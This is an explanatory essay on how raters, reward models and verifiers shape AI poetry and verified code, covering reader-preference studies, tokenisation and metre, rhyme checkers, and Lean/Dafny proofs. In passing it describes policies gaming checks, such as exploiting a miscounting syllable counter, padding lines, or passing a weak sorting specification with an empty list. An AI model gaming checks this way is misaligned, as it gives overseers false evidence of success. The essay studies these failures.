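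The choice of poems weakens the comparison. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a reanalysis of the second experiment, reports that the five human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Dorothea Lasky, while the five AI poems imitated five other poets. Chaucer's English is more than six hundred years old, so readers may have preferred the AI poems partly because they were in modern English. Literary Hub, a books website, criticised the site that Porter and Machery named as their only source of poems, and pointed out that Lasky does not appear on it.

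Porter and Machery tested no experts, so their results cannot show a gap between experts and general readers. Individual critics later came closest to giving an expert verdict on their AI poems. One of them, Davis (2024), titled his critique *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, but he is a computer scientist and knew which poems were AI-generated.

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) found a similar pattern in Czech. Native speakers gave AI poems an average of 2.1 for making sense and human poems 1.7. When the researchers grouped the ratings by who readers believed had written each poem, the difference was larger and reversed, with supposedly human poems averaging 2.4 and supposedly AI poems 1.3. The belief may not have caused the ratings, since readers may equally have assumed that the poems they liked were human.

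This bias should matter less in ordinary preference data, where both answers usually come from models and a rater has no reason to suspect one more than the other. It matters more in the MFA study, where fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the signs of machine authorship, so either change could explain why the experts' votes reversed.

### Two kinds of reader

Some studies report that AI already writes better than people, while others report that it still writes much worse. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain this conflict by differences between readers. They collected five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, reading difficulty, range of topics and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer,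 and recorded which features the model relied on. A clustering program then sorted the readers into two groups by these features, without using data on their professions.

Most general readers were in one group and most critics and professional writers were in the other, with literature students spread across both. Sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability best predicted the first group's choices. Range of topics, rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts of mood best predicted the second group's.

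The share of comparisons in which readers favoured the AI text differed greatly between datasets:

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Synopses by average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Five short stories | Twelve language models | 23.0% |
| Critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
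| Critics and writers | *New Yorker* stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The studies differ in the human writing they used as well as in their readers. Business students compared a model with average writers, while the last group of experts compared models with fiction from the *New Yorker*. Business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories. The features that predict a reader's choices also depend on the texts, because a feature that hardly varies within a dataset cannot predict choices there. The two kinds of reader may be real, but the MFA study is stronger evidence for them because both groups judged the same pairs.

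### Model judges in place of experts

Experts are expensive, so developers would like a language model to judge in their place. Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, tested this on imitations of Tang poetry, which follows strict rules about line length, tone and rhyme. Six small open models wrote about 15,000 poems, then scored their own and one another's work from 1 to 5 for prosody (sound and metre), theme, emotion, imagery and language. Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry used the same scales to score 50 poems from each of Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, the three models with the best scores from their peers.

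The model judges had rated the three almost equally, but the scholars gave Qwen an average of 4.53, Gemma 3.76 and DeepSeek 3.72. The largest difference was in prosody, where Qwen scored 4.46 and Gemma 1.72. Gemma's poems often broke the rules, and a few had English words in the middle of Chinese lines, but the model judges did not penalise these faults.

Over all 150 poems, the rank correlation between the scholars and the model judges was 0.31 for theme, 0.20 for prosody and 0.10 for imagery, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Yet the six model judges agreed with one another most on prosody. Ma and colleagues call this an "echo chamber", in which models trained on similar data share the same blind spots. Averaging the scores of several model judges may therefore fail to correct the errors they share.

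Only one scholar rated each poem, so the study cannot show how often two scholars would agree. The judges were also much weaker than the leading models of 2026. But the prosody result doesn't depend much on the scholars' taste, because the rules of Tang verse are explicit and any reader would consider an English word in a Chinese line a fault.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, used stronger judges on English fiction. They had 26 professional writers read human and AI passages and mark which phrases were original and which did not fit their context. They then asked models to find the same phrases, and scored them from 0 to 100 on a measure that penalises both missed phrases and false alarms. A score of 100 was out of reach because the writers did not always agree. GPT-5, given a few examples, scored about 41 on original phrases, against about 10 for random guessing,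 and about 14 on phrases that did not fit, against 2 for guessing. It was much better at recognising what experts admire than what they object to.

Saakyan and colleagues next compared GPT-5's markings with two sets of 450 preferences. In one, experts had chosen between human and AI imitations of famous authors. The other came from LMArena, a website where the public votes on pairs of model answers. Experts tended to prefer passages in which GPT-5 marked more originality (odds ratio 1.88), and the public may have slightly preferred such passages too (1.24, just short of statistical significance). The public tended to vote against passages in which GPT-5 marked more ill-fitting phrases (0.77), while experts showed no detectable preference either way. GPT-5's markings of awkward phrases may therefore be closer to the public's judgment than to the experts'. However, the two groups judged different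 texts, which could also explain the contrast.

Results from Saakyan and colleagues suggest that reward models can capture at least part of literary quality when the labels contain it. The team tested an existing reward model trained on AI passages paired with versions that expert writers had edited. Passages with higher scores contained more phrases that the 26 writers judged creative, and more that fitted their context. The effects were modest, with odds ratios of about 1.3.

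### From readers' votes to a trained model

The studies of readers leave several gaps in the argument that chatbots write in clichés because general raters voted for clichés. The MFA study did not involve training a reward model on the readers' votes, and Prolific readers may differ from the raters that AI companies use. One theory also attributes chatbots' habit of writing rhyming verse to raters' votes.

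Preference data usually pairs two answers from models, whereas the experts in the MFA study chose between a model's text and a trained writer's. If both answers are full of cliché, the reward model may learn little about it from expert votes, as with pairs of wrong proofs. None of these studies had experts and general readers judge the same pairs of model texts, which is the comparison that matters most for training.

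General readers preferred prompted AI text to human text 57% of the time, but they preferred fine-tuned AI text 70% of the time. The two conditions covered different sets of authors, but Chakrabarty and colleagues also found a gain when they compared the conditions author by author. Fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate on quality for 24 of 30 authors, with a median gain of 13 percentage points. That comparison pools both groups of readers, though general readers cast most of the votes. General readers therefore seem to like the fine-tuned style better than the default one. If their taste had fully shaped the reward, training should have pushed the models towards something like the fine-tuned style.

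Raters may never have had the chance to choose writing like that of the fine-tuned models, because the models they rated did not produce it during training. In that case the problem lies more with the candidate answers than with the raters. Lack of ability is a less likely cause. Fine-tuning and generation cost a median of $81 per author, and results were no better for authors with more text to train on, which suggests that GPT-4o could already do most of what the fine-tuned versions did.

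Some evidence suggests that preference training changes how models write. Marco and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues, which found that aligning models with human preferences through methods such as RLHF lowered their "Creativity Index" by about 30%. The index measures how far a text avoids phrases already found on the web. But rare wording is a poor guide to creativity, since the professional writers in Saakyan and colleagues' data judged about 91% of the most unusual phrases not to be creative. The index was somewhat associated with expert preferences (odds ratio 1.66), so the drop may reflect a real loss of creativity, though probably not one of 30%.

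A better test would examine the reward model itself. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which develops a reward model for storytelling, has a suitable design. Professional screenwriters chose between two continuations of the same story for 500 pairs, and the researchers counted how often the reward model chose the same continuation. If general readers also judged those pairs, the pairs on which the two groups disagreed would show whose taste a reward model had learned. Anyone could run this test on a public reward model.

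### Whose taste should count

All of this assumes that the experts are right, which many people would dispute. In the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, a poetry professor suggests that the preference for AI poems may be a matter of taste. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) remarked that pointing out people's poor taste does little to weaken the result of Porter and Machery's study. A company that sells a chatbot to the public might reasonably decide that it should write clear and simple prose if most customers like that.

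Evidence about the experts gives some support to this view. Their agreement on the quality of prompted text was limited, with a kappa of 0.41. All 28 came from a narrow set of American programmes, so some of that agreement may reflect a shared education. After the experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them and showed them AI passages that they or their colleagues had preferred. Some lost confidence in their judgement. One said she had been "looking primarily for just readability", much the same criterion that the general readers used, and worried that she had chosen the easier passage over the more distinctive one.

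But general readers share little common taste. A kappa of 0.08 means that one reader's choice barely helps predict another's, and the majority for AI text was only 57%. Training can turn a small majority preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose that two styles split readers 57 to 43 and that the policy begins by using each equally often. With the penalty strength of 0.1 from the earlier example, the trained policy would use the more popular style about 95% of the time, so the 43% of readers who prefer the other style would rarely get it.

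Marco and colleagues conclude that evaluation should take account of who is reading, because there may be no single standard of good writing. A developer could apply this in training by learning separate rewards for different audiences, or by grading against criteria written by experts, to the extent that taste can be written down. Either would better serve a novelist who wants criticism of a draft and does not need the average reader's opinion.

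Taste also matters less when the request sets the standard. If a user asks for a passage in the style of David Foster Wallace, a rater who marks it down because they dislike long sentences has misjudged it. Similarly, a poem that breaks the tonal rules doesn't meet a request for regulated Tang verse, even if the reader enjoys it.

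## Syllable counts and poetic metre

Language models have often got syllable counts wrong in poems, although there is much less room to disagree about whether a line has ten syllables than about whether a poem is moving. One explanation is that the models process text in pieces that don't show how words sound. Another is that the people who rated their poems rewarded the wrong things.

### Scanning a line

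A syllable is a unit of speech built around one vowel sound. Speakers stress some syllables more than others, and metre is a regular pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables. To scan a line is to mark that pattern. Iambic pentameter, the usual metre of English sonnets, has five pairs of syllables, each with the stress on the second. This line from Tennyson's "Ulysses" fits it (capitals mark the stresses):

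i CAN | not REST | from TRAV | el: I | will DRINK

Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* that "I" is unstressed at the start of one line and stressed near its end. A dictionary cannot determine the stress in such cases, because the stress on a short word depends on its place in the line.

Syllable counts can vary too, because some words have more than one correct pronunciation. If we change "travel" to "fire", the line has ten syllables for someone who says "fi-er" and nine for someone who says it as one syllable.

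Counting syllables takes more patience than expertise, so a general rater could do it but might not bother. Scanning takes some training.

### What tokens hide

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are chunks of letters that often occur together. The model receives a code number for each token, not the sounds of the words or, usually, their individual letters. Liao and Shi (2026) give the example of "musical" in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*. The word has three syllables, mu-si-cal, but a tokeniser might split it into two tokens, "mus" and "ical", and that split would not fall between syllables.

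The researchers first tested whether models trained only on text contain information about sound. They gave words to six models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and recorded the hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at each layer. They then trained a probe, a simple linear model, to predict a fact about each word from those numbers. If the probe does better on new words than a probe trained on random numbers, the hidden state must carry some information about that fact.

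One probe had to tell 200 rhyming pairs of words from 200 pairs that do not rhyme. Liao and Shi left out rhyming pairs with the same last three letters, so the probe could not rely on shared spelling. Another predicted the number of syllables in each of 2,000 common words. A third predicted each word's phonemes, the individual sounds that make it up. This last test was crude because the probe had to predict arbitrary code numbers for the phonemes. A more flexible probe might have learned pronunciation by itself, and its accuracy would then not have been evidence about the language model.

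They also repeated the rhyme test with slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became "b/o/y" and the tokeniser had to treat each letter separately. The table shows how the results change from the input (0%) to the last layer (100%). Random numbers gave about 50% on rhyme. The syllable score is R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Model and test | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
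|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, rhyme | 63.4% | 64.7% | 66.1% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-2, rhyme with slashes | 71.7% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1, rhyme | 72.5% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1, rhyme with slashes | 56.3% | 85.1% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1, syllable count | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The hidden states carry information about sound, usually most of it in the early and middle layers. Some is lost before the model produces its answer, so a wrong answer does not prove that the information was missing. Slashes helped the rhyme probes in almost every case beyond the input layer, and helped GPT-2 more than Llama. ByT5, a model that reads text byte by byte and so never groups letters, reached 81% with 580 million parameters, about the same as models more than ten times its size reached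 without slashes. But when Liao and Shi asked models directly whether two words rhyme, adding slashes did not reliably improve the answers.

For syllables, they measured how badly a tokeniser's splits fit the word. Their syllabification-tokenization alignment distance (STAD) looks at every gap between two letters:

STAD = gaps where only the tokeniser or only the syllables have a break / all gaps

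"Musical" has six gaps between its letters. The syllables break after the second and fourth letters, and the hypothetical tokeniser breaks after the third. The two sets of breaks differ at three gaps, so the distance is 3/6, or 0.5.

Liao and Shi compared 1,000 words with a distance of zero to 1,000 with a distance above 0.25. On syllable counts, the best R² for Llama 3.1 was 0.94 for the well-aligned words and 0.79 for the others. Most of the other models showed a similar gap.

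Part of this gap comes from the choice of words. When the distance is zero, a word has as many tokens as syllables, so a probe that detects only the number of tokens will get the syllable count right. BERT's results suggest that this happened. Its probe scored 0.999 on aligned words at the input layer, before the model had processed anything, and BERT's input includes each token's position. This shortcut doesn't work for predicting phonemes, where the difference for Llama 3.1 was much smaller, with best scores of 0.39 and 0.35. So tokenisation probably makes sounds harder to learn, but by less than the syllable results suggest. The evidence is also correlational. Liao and Shi found that badly split words tend to have more relatives in other languages, as "music" has "musik", and such words may be difficult for other reasons too.

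Their remedy does not change the tokeniser. They trained Llama 3.1 further on 3,000 general conversations and 1,200 exercises in rhyming, counting syllables and transcribing words. Some of the conversations gave the pronunciation of a word or two in the International Phonetic Alphabet. The model improved on all three tasks when tested on words that were not in the exercises. Accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 65.3% to 64.4% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

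Since the tokeniser stayed the same, tokenisation can't be an absolute barrier. It seems to make the link between spelling and sound harder to learn from ordinary text, and a modest number of correct examples can partly compensate. The same probably applies to reward models, which read the same kind of tokens, so a few labels from poets might not be enough to teach them metre.

### Did raters teach chatbots to rhyme?

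Early users of ChatGPT complained that it rhymed even when they asked for unrhymed verse. Tokenisation is a poor explanation for this, because a model that can't detect rhyme should rhyme too little. A conjecture from around 2023 blames the raters instead:

1. Some of OpenAI's customers asked its models for poems, and raters then had to compare the results.
2. Most of these raters were not poetry readers. They favoured poems that were easy to judge, and anyone can see at a glance that a poem rhymes.
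3. The reward model learned to give rhyming poems high scores. It could not work out from sound whether two words rhyme, so it rewarded only the pairs that it already knew from its training text.
4. The policy learned to use this stock of familiar rhymes everywhere, including in poems that should not rhyme at all.

The conjecture is plausible, and the first step fits what Ouyang and colleagues reported about InstructGPT, whose prompts came mostly from customers. But OpenAI has not published its comparisons of poems, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or which poems won. The third step also relies partly on the tokenisation explanation, which the probes suggest is too strong, since even GPT-2's hidden states contain some information about rhymes between words that are spelled differently.

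The conjecture also predicts that a chatbot trained on feedback from an AI that follows written principles should rhyme less, because such principles don't cover verse. Early impressions of Anthropic's Claude seemed consistent with this, but Claude differed from ChatGPT in many other ways.

A related dispute is whether RLHF causes mode collapse, in which a model's answers become much less varied after training. People first blamed RLHF after seeing mode collapse in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. It later emerged that OpenAI had trained that model without RLHF, by having it imitate answers that people had rated highly. When researchers asked for a random whole number up to 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, showed no such preference. Across several prompts, the original text predictor did not consistently give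 the most varied answers. The researchers also noted that ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks RLHF's penalty for moving far from the starting model.

This weakens the case against RLHF as a general cause of mode collapse, but it matters less for rhyme. If raters prefer rhyming poems, a model that imitates the most highly rated answers will pick up their preference too. The experiments also used only a handful of prompts, mostly requests for numbers. They measured how predictable the next token was, but a model could have many likely next words at each step and still write only rhyming quatrains (four-line stanzas). Some users found text-davinci-003 much more limited in its poetry than text-davinci-002, although they did not measure this.

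Walsh and colleagues measured patterns in ChatGPT's poetry. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 5,760 poems in 24 forms and styles, and compared them with about 3,700 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. They found the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary and scanned a smaller sample by hand for metre.

| | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
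| Poems with at least one rhyme | 65.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Stanzas with four lines | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Mainly iambic poems (sample) | under 40% | almost 74% | about 53% |

Walsh and colleagues describe this as a default style that sometimes returns even when the prompt asks for something else. For example, when they asked for a limerick (five lines rhyming AABBA), GPT-4 wrote five quatrains in rhyming couplets. But GPT-4 wrote fewer iambic poems than GPT-3.5, apparently because it followed prompts more closely and more often avoided regular metre in forms such as haiku and free verse.

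The comparison can't show where the default style came from. Walsh and colleagues tested only finished chatbots, so the style could already have existed before chatbot training, in models that had learned from a great deal of older rhyming verse. In earlier work, Walsh and other colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had memorised 41% of a sample of poems from the same two websites. The choice of subjects may also have encouraged rhyme, since about three quarters were holidays or occasions such as weddings and birthdays, and people expect greeting-card verse to rhyme.

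### An experiment to separate the explanations

The two explanations mainly account for different failures. Tokenisation could make a model miscount syllables, while raters' preferences could make it rhyme when nobody asked. Both could be true, and one experiment could test them by varying the tokens and the raters independently.

Researchers would need two versions of the same open model, one that reads ordinary tokens and one that reads single letters. They would collect pairs of poems written to the same instructions and ask both general raters and trained readers of verse to judge every pair. They would then run preference training on two copies of each version, using one group's labels for each copy. A program would count the syllables and rhymes in new poems from all four models.

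If tokenisation causes the miscounting, the models that take letters as input should keep to the requested syllable counts more often, regardless of who supplied the labels. If general raters cause the unwanted rhyme, it should fall when trained readers supply the labels, regardless of how the text is tokenised. If the models trained on those readers' labels also count syllables more accurately, then labels affect metre too.

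An easier test needs no new training. Some developers release versions of an open model from three stages: as a plain text predictor, after it has learned to imitate good answers, and after preference training. Researchers could ask all three versions for unrhymed verse and count the rhymes. A sharp increase at the last stage would suggest that preference training was the cause. If the first version already rhymed as much as the last, the raters would be an unlikely cause. The test would not show whether the raters liked rhyme or the reward model had represented their choices inaccurately.

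### Scansion and translation in 2026

Calegario and Valença, in *Who Can Scan a Verse?*, tested 24 models on Portuguese verse between December 2025 and February 2026. Portuguese scansion is harder than counting the syllables in each word, because vowels often merge across words. For example, "Teus formosos quinze anos" has eight ordinary syllables, but the last vowel of "quinze" merges with the first vowel of "anos", which leaves seven. Portuguese poets also stop counting at the last stressed syllable, so the line has six metrical syllables.

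Each model had to split 500 lines into poetic syllables and mark the stresses. An exact match required every syllable, stress mark and formatting detail to be right. A looser score, from 0 to 100, compared only the syllables.

| Model | Exact match | Syllable score | Merged syllables found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, three examples | 25.8% | 86.8 | 67.6% |
| GPT-4.1, three examples | 9.2% | 76.5 | 53.9% |
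| Sabiá 4 (Portuguese specialist), three examples | 3.4% | 74.8 | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 82.4% | 97.9 | 96.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best among the models without special training. Many of its failures were near misses. In one line, it correctly merged "que" with the next syllable but counted "se há" as two syllables instead of one.

Fine-tuning on 7,040 scanned lines raised GPT-4.1's score from 9.2% to 82.4%. Some of that gain came from learning the notation, but the score for finding merged syllables, which takes more than correct formatting, also rose from 53.9% to 96.2%. As with Liao and Shi's remedy, the model improved with the same tokeniser, so poor scansion in general models seems to have a lot to do with a lack of correct examples. This supports part of the argument about raters, because ordinary preference data is unlikely to contain many competent judgements of Portuguese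 metre. But the fine-tuned models learned from worked answers, and it is unclear whether votes between two answers would teach the same skill.

The correct answers came from a rule-based program called Aoidos, and some lines have more than one valid scansion. A model that learns to copy the program's choices will score well even where a human expert would choose differently.

Calegario and Valença also tried nine reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. None produced an exact match, but this is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because each model scanned only ten lines and several reached their output limit before finishing. GPT-5 Nano used all its output on reasoning and returned nothing for 80% of the lines. DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.5 on syllables, close to GPT-4.1's score with three examples. Claude Opus 4.6 can also reason before answering, but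 Calegario and Valença tested it without reasoning. The results therefore don't show the best these models could do, and they don't cover models released since February 2026.

Writing in metre is a different task from analysing it. Klumpp (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Rhyme and Metre in LLM-generated Translations of Poetry*, had five models translate all 154 of Shakespeare's sonnets into German and compared the results with five published human translations. A program measured how far each line departed from iambic pentameter, adding 0.2 for a stress in the wrong place and 0.8 or more for most missing or extra syllables. Misplaced stresses counted for less because Shakespeare often moved a stress but kept the number of syllables.

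All five models produced better metre and rhyme when asked to reproduce the original form. When Klumpp gave GPT-4o its own translation and asked it to reproduce the form better, its metre came close to that of the human translators. Its rhymes also improved but remained much worse than theirs. However, translations that kept closer to the form were more likely to contain bad grammar or lines that made no sense.

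The two newer reasoning models, o4-mini and GPT-5, often used identical rhymes, in which even the consonant before the rhyming vowel is the same, as when a word rhymes with itself. German poets usually avoid these. When the prompt asked for the original form, 102 of GPT-5's 154 translations contained at least two such pairs. Klumpp doubts that the models were unable to rhyme properly, since a normal rhyme is easier to find, and suggests that their goal shifted during reasoning.

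### Checking verse by program

A program can check some of these requirements without a rater. Liao and Shi used the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, as did Walsh and colleagues. It lists the phonemes of English words and marks the stress on each vowel. A word has one syllable for each vowel sound. "Travel" has two syllables, with the stress on the first.

A verifier can check a haiku in the common English pattern of five, seven and five syllables by looking up every word in a pronunciation dictionary, counting the vowel sounds in each line, and accepting the poem if the totals are right. A good verifier also allows for different pronunciations. "Fire on the hill" has five syllables if "fire" has two, and four if it has one. The dictionary lists both versions, so the program can accept a line if any combination of listed pronunciations gives the right total. It also needs a rule for names and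 invented words missing from the dictionary.

A developer could use such a program as the reward in RLVR, and the syllable count would no longer depend on the raters' knowledge of verse. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) propose this for Greek rhyme in *LLMs Got Rhythm?* but have not yet done it. They used their verifier during generation instead. A language model writes a short poem, the program checks the rhymes, and the model tries again with a list of its errors, up to 15 times. Greek suits this approach because its spelling marks the stressed syllable.

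They tested it on 26 requests for particular types of rhyme:

| Model | Valid poems without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 42.3% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% | 34.6% |

The low starting figures understate how well the models could rhyme in Greek, because a poem counted as valid only if it used exactly the type of rhyme requested. In one case, the program rejected Claude 3.7's rhyme of "skliró" with "thisavró" because the words also share the "r" before the final vowel, which makes the rhyme richer than the type requested. With the verifier, Claude 3.7 met all the simplest requests, but no model met the most complicated ones, which combined several features.

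Some of the improvement may come from having more attempts. If Claude 3.7 had a 3.8% chance of success each time, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one valid poem about 44% of the time, even without feedback. That estimate is rough because the 3.8% rate comes from one valid poem out of 26. A fairer comparison would give the model 15 attempts without telling it what was wrong.

In *Refining Metrical Constraints in LLM-Generated Poetry with Feedback*, Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira used a similar loop for English syllable counts with two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They asked for four-line poems with 8, 10 or 13 syllables per line. Nearly every first draft had at least one line of the wrong length. Either a language model or a rule-based program called Erato then gave the models feedback on each faulty line for up to ten rounds.

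Feedback from either source helped, but Erato's helped more. In a small test of syllable counting, Erato was right 76% of the time, Gemma 62% and Llama 25%. Erato also made the final assessment of the poems, which probably favoured the models that had received its feedback. With Erato's feedback, Llama met the syllable requirement in most cases, but its share of rhyming lines fell from 0.70 to 0.18 across all its sessions with feedback. It often fixed a short line by adding a word at the end, where the rhyme had been. Gemma tended to rewrite whole pairs of lines and kept its rhymes, but improved less on syllables.

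A syllable counter's mistakes can end up in the poem. In one example, Llama had to write four 13-syllable lines about a briefcase. After five rounds, the evaluator accepted a poem that began "Leather-bound and sturdy frame structure strongly", which has 11 syllables. The evaluator had counted two too many since the first draft, so the model stopped adding words too early. In training, a policy could learn to exploit such errors, much as it exploits a flawed reward model. Before using a counter as a reward, developers should test it on lines whose syllables people have counted.

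Metre is harder to verify than syllable count, because the program also has to decide which short words carry a stress. Expert scansions can help. *TrochAIc* (Glaser, 2025) provides more than 100,000 scanned lines of eighteenth-century iambic pentameter and uses them to train small models to scan. For this kind of task, experts' knowledge may be more useful for building the verifier than for choosing the better poem in each pair.

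### Correct verse and good verse

The other three lines of the briefcase poem do have 13 syllables, but the last one reaches that number by ending in "slowly today", which adds nothing to the meaning. The program checks only the syllable count, so it did not flag the padding. If a syllable counter were the only reward, training would favour such padding whenever it was the easiest way to reach the target.

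A rhyme checker has similar limits. Claude 4.5 sometimes invented Greek words to complete a rhyme. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina admired some of these, such as "pyrafí", a word for "fire-coloured" modelled on the Greek for "golden", but others meant nothing. Both kinds can pass a test of sound alone. A checker that compares only the ends of words would also accept the identical rhymes in GPT-5's sonnets. Klumpp's program rejected them because he had added a rule that the consonant before the rhyming sound must differ. Writing that rule takes some knowledge of German verse.

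A developer could use a program to reject poems that break the form and a reward model to choose among the rest. Raters would no longer need to count syllables, but the choice among correct poems would still depend on their taste, and lay readers and experts often disagree about which poem is better.

Some good poems would also fail the program's test. Excluding outliers, every sonnet GPT-4 wrote for Walsh and colleagues had exactly 14 lines, while the human sonnets varied more in length. One human sonnet, by Bino A. Realuyo, has 15 lines and ends by calling the extra line a rebellion.

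## Formal verification of programs and proofs

A proof checker can verify far more than a syllable counter, which checks one narrow property of a poem. Users can state almost any precise requirement, and the proof checker checks step by step whether an argument shows that a program or theorem meets it. Engineers use proof checkers on software that must not fail, because a proof covers every possible input, including those nobody tested.

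Mathematicians turned to formal verification when human reading proved too unreliable. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, that combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. After years of work, the journal's referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

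### How a proof checker works

Leonardo de Moura developed Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, at Microsoft Research in 2013. A user writes a theorem in Lean's formal language, followed by a proof. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, adds them to get 2m + 2n, and rewrites that as 2(m + n), which is even. Lean checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions, or theorems it has already checked. The proof passes or fails regardless of its style. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, so anyone who scores proofs automatically has to reject files that contain it.

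Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a similar tool for the language Rust. Programmers write conditions alongside their code, and an automated solver tries to prove that the code always meets them. If the solver can't find a proof, the programmer adds hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tan (2026) writes that more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express, while Lean requires more work but allows a wider range of mathematics.

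### Code, specification and proof

A verified program has three parts. The code is what runs, the specification states what the code must do, and the proof shows that the code meets the specification. Here is a complete Dafny program that claims to sort a list of whole numbers:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
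}
```

The line that begins with "ensures" requires that no number in the output b be larger than a number after it. The code ignores the input and returns an empty list, which has no two numbers in the wrong order. The program therefore meets its specification for every input, and the solver can prove this without hints.

Some obvious repairs leave other holes. If the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program given [3, 1, 2] can return [0, 0, 0]. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, it can return [1, 1, 1]. The condition that closes the hole is that the output must be a permutation of the input, with the same numbers each appearing the same number of times:

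```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With this line added, [1, 2, 3] is the only acceptable answer for [3, 1, 2].

A specification can also be too strict. If it required each number to be strictly larger than the one before, no program could sort [2, 2] correctly. If it included a condition that no input can meet, every program would pass. And a specification that is complete for numbers may be incomplete for other data. When a program sorts employees by age, two people of the same age could come out in either order, but the user may want them to stay in their original order, and the formula doesn't show whether they do.

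The reward from a proof checker therefore measures exactly whether the code meets the specification, but not whether the specification is right. Judging the specification requires someone who can read the formula and knows what the program is for. A general rater comparing two specifications for sorting might well prefer the one without the permutation condition because it is shorter.

Experts find this work slow too. Tan gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to use Lean to check a theorem by Peter Scholze. A team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem.

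### Do raters explain the weak results?

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests how well off-the-shelf language models can write verified programs. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for writing both code and proof from a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages, of which 10,868 passed quality checks. Models usually had five attempts at a task and received the error messages after each failure.

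In September 2025, the success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Automation is a more likely explanation for this pattern than the limits of general raters, since the solvers behind Dafny and Verus fill in routine steps that a Lean proof has to spell out. Most general raters can read none of the three languages, so their ignorance would not predict a success rate three times as high in one as in another. The task sets also differed. About 63% of the usable Lean tasks came from FVAPPS, a collection that the other two languages lacked, and some of its tasks require several functions that work together.

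Training data is also scarce. Tan describes the body of verified code as orders of magnitude smaller than libraries of mathematical proofs. Among the benchmarks that Bursuc and colleagues list, the largest for theorem proving had 183,000 problems, while the existing ones for verification and vericoding had fewer than 1,000 each. Verified code takes so much labour that few programmers write it. According to Tan, published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code.

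Models improved despite these obstacles. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best models' success rate on the easier task of proving that existing Dafny code meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Their study does not separate the causes of that rise, which may include the automatic checking of every attempt and general models' rapid improvement at code and mathematics.

Tan (2026) ran a more direct test in Lean, keeping the model fixed and changing only how it searched for a proof. In the simpler version, the model wrote a proof, read Lean's error messages and tried to repair it. In the fuller version, a program split the proof into smaller goals, worked on them separately, looked up relevant theorems and abandoned attempts that were making no progress. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, the fuller version raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. No reward was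 involved, so the improvement shows that the model already had much of the necessary ability, which the simpler search did not use.

VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, originally required models to write the specification as well as the code and the proof, and to finish the code before starting the proof. Tan's search solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved VERINA tasks. Its early results were weak on Dalek-Bench, which Tan built from a real cryptography library. Limited search therefore explains part of the shortfall, but large projects remained difficult for this system.

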